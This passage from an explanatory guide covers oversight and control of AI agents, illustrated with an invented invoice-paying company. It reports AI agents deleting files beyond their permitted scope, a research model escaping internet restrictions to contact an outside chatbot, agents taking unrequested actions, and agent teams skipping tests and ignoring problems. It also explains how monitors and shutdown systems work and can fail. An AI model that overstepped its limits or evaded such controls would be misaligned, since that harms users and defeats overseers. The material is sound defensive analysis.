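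Crane concludes that instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Two later incidents, described in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), support this. In September, a coding agent deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its instructions allowed it to change only a test copy. It misjudged where the copy ended because a Windows feature made one folder lead to another. An agent can therefore break a rule without anything in its output suggesting that it meant to. In November, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. He recovered them only because Dropbox kept old versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

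### Limits for the invoice agent

Under the principle of least privilege, each account gets only the access its job requires. The invoice agent needs to read orders, delivery records and bank details, and to request payments, write to the ledger and email suppliers. It doesn't need to edit the supplier file, and it can do its job with a mail tool that accepts only addresses from that file.

People tend to grant too much access, because a missing permission causes an error message on the first day, while an unnecessary one may cause no trouble for years. The company can correct for this by removing any permission the agent hasn't used in three months. It should also search the agent's computer for passwords and tokens, since the agent at PocketOS effectively had the access given by every credential it could find.

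A spending cap limits the total as well as each payment. Suppose the company normally pays suppliers no more than €1 million a day. A daily cap of €1.2 million would rarely block legitimate payments, and it would cut the most the company could lose in a day from €5 million to €1.2 million. It wouldn't stop someone from stealing €50,000 a day, which would add up to €2 million in 40 working days. The weekly limit on payments to new or recently changed accounts is better suited to preventing that.

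The company could release each payment a day after the agent requests it. Suppliers often allow 30 days for payment, so a day's delay does little harm, whereas a bank transfer is hard to reverse. The delay would help only if a person or a program checked the payment in the meantime. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast", so the agent could still look up orders and draft emails at full speed.

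He also writes that Railway's built-in agent leaves every destructive change for the user to review. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, complained that the agent had deleted a database disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. Nobody has verified the complaint, but a company can test the safeguard on a disk it doesn't need instead of relying on either account.

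Finally, the agent should have its own account. Railway's system treated the agent's command like any other with a valid token, because nothing in the request distinguished an agent from an employee's script. If the invoice agent borrows a clerk's login, the payment records will show only the clerk's name, and the company can't disable the agent without locking her out. Short-lived credentials add some protection, since a token someone left in a file soon stops working.

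### Stopping an agent that is already running

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central shutdown system for the company's research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), explains the mechanism. A monitoring program sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. When that job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job is still authorised and refuses the request if it isn't. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent authorisations. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

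If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. It suits invoices, because most suppliers won't notice a payment that arrives a day late, but it would be a bad choice for an agent that routes emergency calls.

OpenAI learned in September that an alert is of little use if the automatic shutdown fails. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, a research model found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, so the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

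For the invented company, shutting the agent down in 35 seconds rather than two and a half hours could make a large difference. If the agent spreads 1,000 invoices over an eight-hour day, it handles one every 29 seconds. It could make one or two more payments in 35 seconds, worth at most €10,000, or about 310 in two and a half hours, worth up to €1.6 million. But the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so even a 35-second shutdown would have come too late. Shutdown protects a company from harm that repeats or grows, but the company needs permissions or a delay to protect it from a single irreversible action.

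Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, and OpenAI's services for customers use other arrangements. The invented company needs an off switch that it controls, and the best place for one is the payment system. If an employee disables the agent's account there, the agent's payments stop even if the vendor's software keeps running. The company should test this regularly, including at night, when the person who knows how to do it may be unavailable.

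Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause an error. If the agent has paid €1,840 for the chairs but hasn't yet recorded the payment in the ledger, it may pay again after a restart. Before the agent restarts, a program should compare the bank's list of payments with the ledger.

### Checking an action before it happens

A runtime check is a program that examines each action an agent requests and decides what happens to it. For the payment of €1,840, it could work like this:

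1. The agent requests the payment. The program records the request, the time and the agent's account.
2. The program looks up the order, the delivery record, the supplier's bank details and past payments itself, without relying on the agent's note that they match.
3. It compares these facts with the company's rules. For example, the amount must be no more than €5,000, and nobody may have paid the same invoice before.
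4. It allows, blocks, pauses or escalates the payment, and records the decision with the reasons.
5. If it has allowed the payment, it passes the request to the payment system.

An automatic check would block a second payment of the same invoice, because no approval could justify it. It would pause a payment if the delivery record was missing, since the warehouse may enter it tomorrow. It would send a correct invoice for €6,000 to a manager, who has the authority to approve it. When several rules apply, the check should use the strictest result.

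### Approvals that go stale

An approval that was correct when given can be wrong by the time the agent acts on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The old approval is still on file, so a system that only checks whether an approval exists will pay the claim.

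They propose storing every fact, rule and authority that an approval depended on. If any of these changes, the approval lapses and the program decides again. An unrelated change, such as a new phone number for the customer, leaves the approval in force. If the estimate later returns to $4,800, the old approval remains invalid because the record shows that the case changed in between. Immediately before payment, the program checks again that the approval is current, and no new information may enter the record between that check and the payment.

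The same thing can happen with the chairs. If the invoice agent gets approval at nine in the morning for a payment that goes out at five, and the warehouse reports at noon that four chairs arrived broken, the company may no longer want to pay the full €1,840.

Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 cases they wrote themselves, 27 with a planned failure and 15 without. A program replayed each case as a fixed series of events, without a live agent. It ran each case once with their design and once with a system that checks an action only when the agent first proposes it.

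| Result | Single check | Proposed design |
|---|---|---|
| Stale approvals found, out of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Harmful actions that took effect, out of 23 that should not have gone ahead | 15 | 1 |
| Actions sent to a person, out of 43 | 5 | 14 |

The design held 14 of the 15 affected actions in time. In the other case, the facts changed after the action had been sent but before it took effect, so the company in the example had to compensate for it. The design also held one harmless action, in which an amount had changed but stayed within the same limit.

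The comparison strongly favours the design, because a system that never rechecks approvals can't find a stale one. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a simpler program that applies the current rules just before payment might catch many of the same changes. It would have caught the rise to $7,200, for example. They haven't compared their design with such a program or tried the design in a working company. Two of the four give email addresses at runctrl.ai, which suggests they have a commercial interest in runtime control.

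The replay does show the benefit of listing the facts an approval depends on. In five further cases, 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed each approval. A version that treated every change as relevant made 74 new decisions and cancelled five approvals unnecessarily, while the version with a list of relevant facts made no new decisions. But the list has to be complete. If the company forgets to include damage reports from the warehouse, the payment for the broken chairs will go out. The design also can't stop a payment that someone makes through the bank's website, because the request never reaches the program.

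### Fixed rules and AI monitors

A monitor is a program, sometimes itself an AI model, that examines an agent's actions and can raise an alarm or block them. The simplest monitors follow fixed rules, for example by comparing two invoice numbers. They are cheap to run, they give the same answer every time, and no wording in an invoice can override them. But they can't interpret meaning. If a supplier asks whether the company wants 40 more chairs, and the agent replies "yes, that would be great", a fixed rule won't detect that the agent has placed an order.

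An AI monitor can read the email and recognise the promise. But it will miss some promises and flag some harmless replies, and injected text in the supplier's message may manipulate the monitor as well as the agent. It also costs more to run, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

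A company can combine an AI monitor with fixed rules by having the monitor produce a score and a rule determine what happens next. In the design by Bhadane and colleagues, an action with a doubtful score may go ahead under observation if it is reversible, but goes to a person if it is irreversible. The monitor can still be wrong, but anyone who reads the record can see what score it gave and why the program acted as it did.

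The company also has to decide what happens before someone reviews an alarm. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI stops a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The invoice agent could handle about 60 invoices in that time. Since suppliers can wait, the company should hold the flagged payment at once and let the others continue.

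### How many alarms are real

Suppose an AI monitor checks all 1,000 invoices a day, five of which are bad. It catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. On average, it catches 4.5 bad invoices and flags about 20 good ones, so fewer than five of its roughly 24 daily alarms are real.

The general formula for the share of real alarms is

p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of bad invoices, c is the share of them that the monitor catches, and f is the share of good invoices it wrongly flags. Here the result is 18%. It is low because good invoices outnumber bad ones by 199 to one, so even a small error rate on the good ones produces more alarms than all the bad ones together.

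| Bad invoices caught | Good invoices flagged | Alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 24 | 18% |
| 99% | 2% | 25 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 9 | 47% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 5 or 6 | 82% |

This monitor would save far more than it costs to check its alarms, even though four out of five are false. At two minutes per alarm and €30 an hour, checking them costs about €24 a day, or €6,000 a year. The errors it catches would have cost €1,800 a day, or €450,000 a year. The saving depends on the clerk continuing to check each alarm carefully after many false ones.

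Having a second monitor check the alarms first would save €5,000 of the clerk's time a year but cost the company about €45,000, because the second monitor would dismiss about one real error every two days. This assumes that it is as accurate as the first and that its mistakes are independent, in which case only four or five alarms a day would remain and 91% of them would be real. Two monitors built on similar models would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second would remove fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests.

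### Noticing gradual change

Checking each action separately can miss a slow decline in an agent's performance, because no single invoice looks unusual. Levy and Berger's July 2026 proposal for continuous assurance addresses this by testing the whole agent against its readiness contract, at regular intervals and after known changes. Their map of the agent's dependencies also includes its schedule and the people and systems that use its output.

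Each check produces a record of what failed, how strong the evidence is, how serious the failure is and what would fix it. For a minor agent, the record goes only to its owner. If a business process relies on the agent, the record also goes to an administrator, and the company may restrict the agent until someone fixes the problem. Levy and Berger worry most about "silent degradation", in which an agent loses part of its data but keeps producing plausible output until it is too late to recover.

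A readiness check can find an expired permission, but detecting a slow rise in errors requires counting them. The invoice agent makes about 25 costly errors a week. If they occur independently, chance will move the count up or down by about five in a typical week. A jump to 50 would therefore stand out immediately, but a rise to 30 would look like normal variation.

A company that only compares each week's errors with the previous week's can miss a large increase. If errors grow by 2% a week, no single week will look alarming, but after a year the agent will make about 70 errors a week, nearly three times as many as at the start. The company should instead compare each week's count with the error level at which it approved the agent.

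In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page published a method that adds up small differences until they become visible. Each week, the company subtracts 27.5 from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero. While the agent averages 25 errors a week, the total usually stays near zero. If the average rises to 30, the total grows by 2.5 a week and after about ten weeks reaches 25, the threshold for investigating. By then, the extra errors have cost about €20,000. A lower threshold would give an earlier warning but more false alarms.

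This assumes that the company learns about errors soon after they happen, but it may find out about a wrongly rejected invoice only when the supplier complains a month later. Other figures change faster, such as the number of invoices the agent passes to a clerk. If that number drops from its usual 50 a day to 25, the drop is unlikely to be chance, and the company can see it the same day. The agent may have got better at its job, or it may have stopped noticing part-deliveries. Someone can find out which by checking the invoices it no longer passes on.

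### What an audit trail has to contain

If the agent pays a wrong invoice, the company will want to know what happened, and so may a court. To reconstruct the payment, it needs:

- everything in the model's input, including the standing instructions, the invoice and any notes from memory
- the exact version of the model that answered, in case the provider substituted another
- the account the agent used and what that account could do at the time
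- each tool request and the tool's actual response
- the rules that the runtime check applied, in the version then in force, and its decision
- the name of anyone who approved the payment, and what their screen showed

The order of events matters too, because an approval at noon means something different if the broken chairs were discovered at eleven. The agent must not be able to change the record, and each new event should be added at the end without altering earlier ones.

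A record needs the underlying facts as well as the agent's summary of them. Bhadane and colleagues give the example of an insurance application for property worth $8.2 million. A program finds three ways in which the application departs from the insurer's guidelines. The agent writes that there is "one material issue" and recommends accepting the application, and a junior employee without the necessary authority approves it based on that summary. If the record contains only the summary, nobody can discover the error later. Their design therefore stores facts, the agent's statements and the monitors' scores as different kinds of entry. Similarly, the invoice company should keep the delivery record as well as the agent's note that 40 chairs had arrived.

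With such a record, the company can reproduce the check's decision exactly, because fixed rules produce the same result from the same facts. It usually can't reproduce the agent's behaviour this way, so it should save the agent's original output. A company can test its audit trail by picking an old payment at random and asking someone who wasn't involved to explain it from the record alone.

### Whether agents can check agents

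A company could also ask a second agent to review the first one's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this and other ways of organising agents. Its main experiments compared what one agent produced alone with what a team produced. In the team, a manager agent divided a programming job among eight coding agents, all running on the same Anthropic model.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000, so they couldn't do both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. With Opus 4.1, an older model, the gap was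 about five points.

A more capable model doesn't always have a larger gap. On a second job, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different job, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will do.

Review by other agents didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. They also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these approaches consistently brought the teams up to the level of a single agent.

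The proposed explanation is diffusion of responsibility, psychology's term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also act. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer problems. When they found one outside their own part of the job, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. On the sepsis job, differences in testing, finding and trying to fix problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On the news job, the link was much weaker.

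In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and appointed one agent as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis job, the share of cases caught rose by about 26 points with the safety lead alone, 15 with the document alone and 32 with both. On the news job, using both brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of the single agent.

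Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the study covers only Anthropic's models. Because the goals conflicted, some of the teams' lower safety scores also reflect lower costs or more readers. The study doesn't test a reviewer that runs on a different model from the agents it checks. Such a reviewer might notice different mistakes.

Suppose the invented company uses one agent to read invoices, another to match them with orders and a third to pay them. Each may do its own part correctly while none of them checks the bank details. If the company adds a fourth agent as a checker, that agent should be responsible for the whole payment, have access to the original records and be able to hold any payment. Because the checker is also an AI and will miss some errors, it should be able to stop a payment that the fixed rules allow, but not release one that they have stopped.

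### A large invoice in three parts

Suppose a supplier delivers desks and sends an invoice for €12,000, which is above the agent's €5,000 limit. The agent has instructions to avoid late payments, so it emails the supplier to suggest splitting the bill into three invoices of €4,000 each, and the supplier agrees. The runtime check finds that the invoices have different numbers, that each is below the limit, that the desks have arrived and that the total matches the order. It allows all three payments.

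The agent has stayed within its permissions, but no manager has seen the €12,000 purchase. An instruction not to split invoices might have prevented this, but the agent could fail to follow it. The company can instead fix the permission by applying the €5,000 limit to the total a supplier bills under one order.

The new limit would also catch an honest supplier who delivers €12,000 worth of desks in three lots and bills for each one. Both cases should go to a manager, because the company set the limit so that a person would look at large purchases. This holds even though an AI monitor could probably tell the two cases apart by reading the emails. If there are 20 such orders a day and each takes two minutes, the extra approvals will cost €10,000 a year at a manager's rate of €60 an hour.

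## What human oversight can and cannot do

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person understand, stop or reverse what an AI system does, such as a rule that sends a €12,000 order for desks to a manager for approval. The rule protects the company only if the manager examines the order before approving it, and experiments with people who supervise AI systems suggest that many would approve it without doing so.

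### Three ways to involve a person

A company can have a person approve each action, for example by requiring a clerk to approve every payment before it is sent. Engineers call this a human in the loop. The company can instead have a person watch the agent and intervene when something looks wrong, which engineers call a human on the loop. Or someone can set limits in advance and review the results later, for example by capping payments at €5,000 and checking 50 of them every Friday.

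Approving each action takes the most work and slows every payment. Watching takes less work, but the clerk has to notice a bad payment without being prompted, while a new invoice goes by every 29 seconds. Limits work even when nobody is watching, but the Friday review may catch a €1,840 theft too late to recover the money.

Under any of these arrangements, the person needs information that doesn't come only from the agent, the competence to judge it, enough time and the authority to refuse. The person must also still be able to stop the action. One missing condition can make the others useless. A skilled, careful clerk who sees only the agent's note that 40 chairs arrived can't tell that the warehouse received 36, and nobody at PocketOS could have interrupted a deletion that took nine seconds.

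### The argument for a human reviewer

The argument that a human reviewer makes an autonomous workflow safe has four premises:

1. A person sees every harmful action before it takes effect.
2. The person has the information and skill to recognise it as harmful.
3. The person actually checks.
4. If the person refuses, the action doesn't happen.

Whether a person can review every action depends mostly on cost. If a clerk takes three minutes per invoice, reviewing 1,000 invoices a day takes 50 hours, which would require more than six full-time clerks. At €30 an hour, that costs €1,500 a day. If the clerks caught 70% of the five costly errors, they would save €1,400. Preventing the €2 million fraud as well would save only another €80 a day on average, so the review would still cost slightly more than it saved.

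Even a reviewer with enough time may lack the information or skill to recognise a bad payment. After a thief changed the account number in both the supplier file and the invoice, a clerk comparing the two would have approved the payment, as the agent did. Steep argues in *Unlimited Liability* that training physicians to review an AI system's suggestions is not an adequate control if they lack the time or the independent competence to evaluate them.

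Whether a person's refusal stops an AI's action depends on system permissions and on the workplace. For example, a payment system can make a clerk's refusal final, but she may stop refusing if her manager can release the payment anyway or complains whenever a supplier is paid late.

Researchers have studied the remaining premise, that the person actually checks, more than the others, and many of their results are discouraging.

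### Automation bias and fading attention

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a clerk approves a duplicate invoice because the agent marked it "matched". In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

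Attention also declines during long periods of passive monitoring, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Unlike automation bias, which can mislead a clerk on her first invoice of the morning, the vigilance decrement grows as the day goes on without incident. Htin's article *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, in Harvard's law and technology digest, gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. The device that controlled the engines' thrust had malfunctioned, and the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes.

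*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes a Georgia Tech experiment that tested whether people would stop relying on a machine after watching it fail. A robot secretly controlled by a researcher led volunteers to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. With some of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through.

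In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, even though half of them had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. The full study had 42 volunteers, including those in smaller follow-up tests. In one of these tests, the robot pointed to a dark, obstructed room with no visible exit. Only some people headed for the room, but most still didn't leave the way they had come in. Htin writes that every participant followed the robot towards a blocked exit, which confuses this follow-up with the main experiment.

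According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers considered other reasons why the volunteers may have followed the robot. The volunteers may have sensed that they were in no danger, wanted to be polite or thought that the experiment required it. Most were students, and each made a single decision in a smoky building, while a clerk makes many in a quiet office. The experiment is good evidence that seeing a machine fail doesn't always make people wary of it, but it can't be used to predict how many bad invoices a clerk would approve.

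### How often users of coding agents say yes

Coding agents provide better data on routine approvals because many ask before running a command. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Earlier that year, the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

Many users turn approval requests off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Users seem to become more permissive with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. After about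 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Users who approve 97% of commands may still be checking them carefully, because most commands are harmless. A perfect reviewer of the invoice agent would approve 99.5% of its payments. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. They may read plans more carefully than commands, or plans may need changing more often. To find out whether people are checking, someone has to show them an action they should refuse.

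In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

Anthropic's automated check, an AI model that reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. With a person added to the automated check, the share of dangerous commands stopped would therefore have risen by less than one percentage point.

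Anthropic was defending its decision to replace manual approval with this automated check as the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and someone whose own database is at risk would probably read more carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. In its earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The company conceded that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who did review every action carefully.

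### What reviewers miss, and how sure they are

Reviewers who miss an error often feel confident that they haven't. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic programming skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. On two tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic tests didn't reveal. The participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. After 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

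The time participants spent on a task was a better sign of whether they had fixed the hidden fault than their confidence was. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. This doesn't prove that working more slowly would have helped, because fixing a fault also takes time. Skill seemed to matter too, though the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

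Professional expertise offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up the readers' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

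Other medical studies had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized study in which physicians who used a language model showed significant automation bias.

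People may also approve actions they never asked for. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

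| How participants controlled the agent | Requests for approval | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| They approved or refused every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| An AI model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| They set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 on average | About 40% |

Rules set in advance gave less protection than one might expect, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until an agent was waiting for an answer. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, users had approved 133 when asked.

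Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Even among people who decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, perhaps because they found the call helpful. Yan also recruited part of the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended. The difference between that group and the AI-reviewer group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, people in all three groups felt about equally in control.

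### How much a reviewer adds to a monitor

The invented company can give its reviewer less to read by using the AI monitor described earlier, which raises about 24 alarms a day. At three minutes each, a full review takes about 73 minutes and costs €37. The monitor catches 90% of the bad invoices, and the clerk rejects, say, 70% of those. Together they stop

0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

or 63% of the bad invoices, about three of the five a day. This saves €1,260 a day and leaves errors that cost €185,000 a year. If clerks reviewed all 1,000 invoices and also caught 70% of the bad ones, they would save another €140 a day but cost almost €1,500 more.

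The clerk's review lowers the share of bad invoices the company stops. If the company rejected every invoice the monitor flagged, it would stop 90% of the bad ones, but it would also refuse to pay about 20 good ones a day. The clerk mainly helps by getting those good invoices paid, but she also releases some of the bad ones.

The 70% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the clerk did no better than Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6%, she and the monitor would stop only about 12% of the bad invoices. That would still save €245 a day for €37 of work, so the company couldn't tell from the savings alone that she was missing most of the errors. A clerk who knows that each invoice has raised an alarm would probably do better, but the company needs to measure her performance.

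### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure, or AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

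The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the companies that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities.

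As of December 2026, companies don't yet have to comply with either article. Both were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for those uses and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that replaces the model in an old hiring tool may therefore have to work out whether that is a significant design change.

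The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, because paying suppliers is not one of the listed uses. The examples given by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, all involve other kinds of use. But IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* points out that the classification depends on a system's purpose and how a company uses it. If the invented company let the same agent decide which self-employed customers could buy on credit, the agent might become high-risk without any change to its software.

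The Act does not specify how a company should prove that its oversight is effective. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. The evidence favours measurement. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study knew that the tests were incomplete and still missed most of the hidden faults, so making reviewers aware of automation bias may do little to reduce it.

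### Oversight on paper

A company sued for negligence may point to its human reviewer as proof that it took care. Htin argues that courts shouldn't accept this unless the reviewer could do the job. Laws that require a person to be present often assume that the person can notice and prevent a failure. Automation bias and fading attention often make this unlikely, and a precaution that hardly reduces the chance of harm is weak evidence of reasonable care.

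If the company has one clerk approve all 1,000 invoices in an eight-hour day, she has 29 seconds for each, about a sixth of the time she needs. Htin would call this a "warm body" role. Such a reviewer may also become a "liability sponge" who absorbs blame for a badly designed system. Htin's example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been streaming a television show and faced a charge of negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

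Htin would instead find a company negligent if it put a person in charge without designing the role around what people can do. Reviewers should do active tasks that slow them down, see how uncertain the system is and practise responding to its failures. Htin also wants developers to be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless they can show they followed a recognised standard.

The criticism of nominal oversight is convincing, but parts of the remedy are less so. Htin recommends design frameworks, including one with 36 questions. A company could answer them all and still employ a reviewer who misses most errors, so its oversight would still be nominal. A record of how many test errors the reviewer caught would be better evidence of care.

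Htin also argues that when an AI system detects patterns in a scan that doctors can't see, the cost of checking its output approaches infinity. But people can often check a conclusion without repeating the reasoning behind it. A doctor can order a biopsy, and a clerk can call the warehouse. A court could still weigh the cost of these checks against the risk.

### What people contribute

People are still useful because they do more than catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that they also bring context, preferences and expertise, and can adapt when requirements change or something unexpected happens. A clerk may know that the chair supplier's warehouse flooded last week, which explains an odd invoice, or that the company has promised to pay a struggling supplier early. The agent may not have access to any record of these facts.

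A person can also make a decision more legitimate. A supplier whose invoice the agent has rejected twice has good reason to want someone who can listen and change the outcome. The company can also ask an employee to explain an approval and hold her to her answer. A language model can produce an explanation, but it bears no consequences if the explanation is false. These benefits depend on the employee having real power over the decision. If she doesn't, the supplier still can't get the rejection reversed, and she is blamed for an outcome she didn't control.

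The experiments may also understate how well reviewers perform at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something unlike their jobs. All of the four used experts doing realistic work. The survey suggests that much of the bias came from a lack of incentive to review properly. The radiologists are a strong counterexample because reading mammograms is part of their job, although no patient's treatment depended on their answers in the experiment.

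A randomized trial with real patients is somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had help from the chatbot and those of doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying its conclusions. They may have judged its output carefully or largely ignored it, and the comparison doesn't show how often they would have caught a serious mistake.

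### Designing a better review

The company can measure how well its clerk reviews invoices by planting errors. Suppose it adds two false invoices a day to her alarms, and the payment system blocks payment on them whatever she decides. After 20 working days, she has rejected 28 of the 40. Her catch rate is then probably between 55% and 82%. That range is a far better basis for planning than a guess of 70%. The exercise takes six minutes a day. The planted invoices should resemble the errors the agent makes, since a clerk who catches obvious fakes may still miss a subtle duplicate.

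Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, though the evidence is thin. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If the effect fades that quickly, a planted error each month would do little for attention. Participants also improved from 28% to 51% between the first and second rounds of tasks, after seeing their first-round results. The feedback may have helped, but so may practice, and the study had no comparison group without feedback.

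Rotating reviewers is a sensible response to the decline that Anthropic measured after 50 requests. At three minutes per invoice, a clerk would reach her fiftieth after two and a half hours. The study did not test whether a break restores attention, so the company should compare the clerk's results on planted errors early and late in a shift before setting a schedule. Rotation also helps preserve skills if some clerks spend their time away from reviewing processing invoices without the agent. Steep recommends keeping a share of high-stakes work free of AI for this reason.

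Asking reviewers for reasons can make them think, but they can also type "looks fine" for every case. It is better to ask for something they can learn only by checking. For example, the clerk could enter the number of chairs on the delivery record before the screen shows the agent's conclusion. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Htin describes a similar design for judges, who would record their reasoning before seeing a computer's risk score.

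Explanations from the agent are less reliable. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A screen that shows the invoice next to the delivery record makes checking easier than a fluent paragraph explaining why they match.

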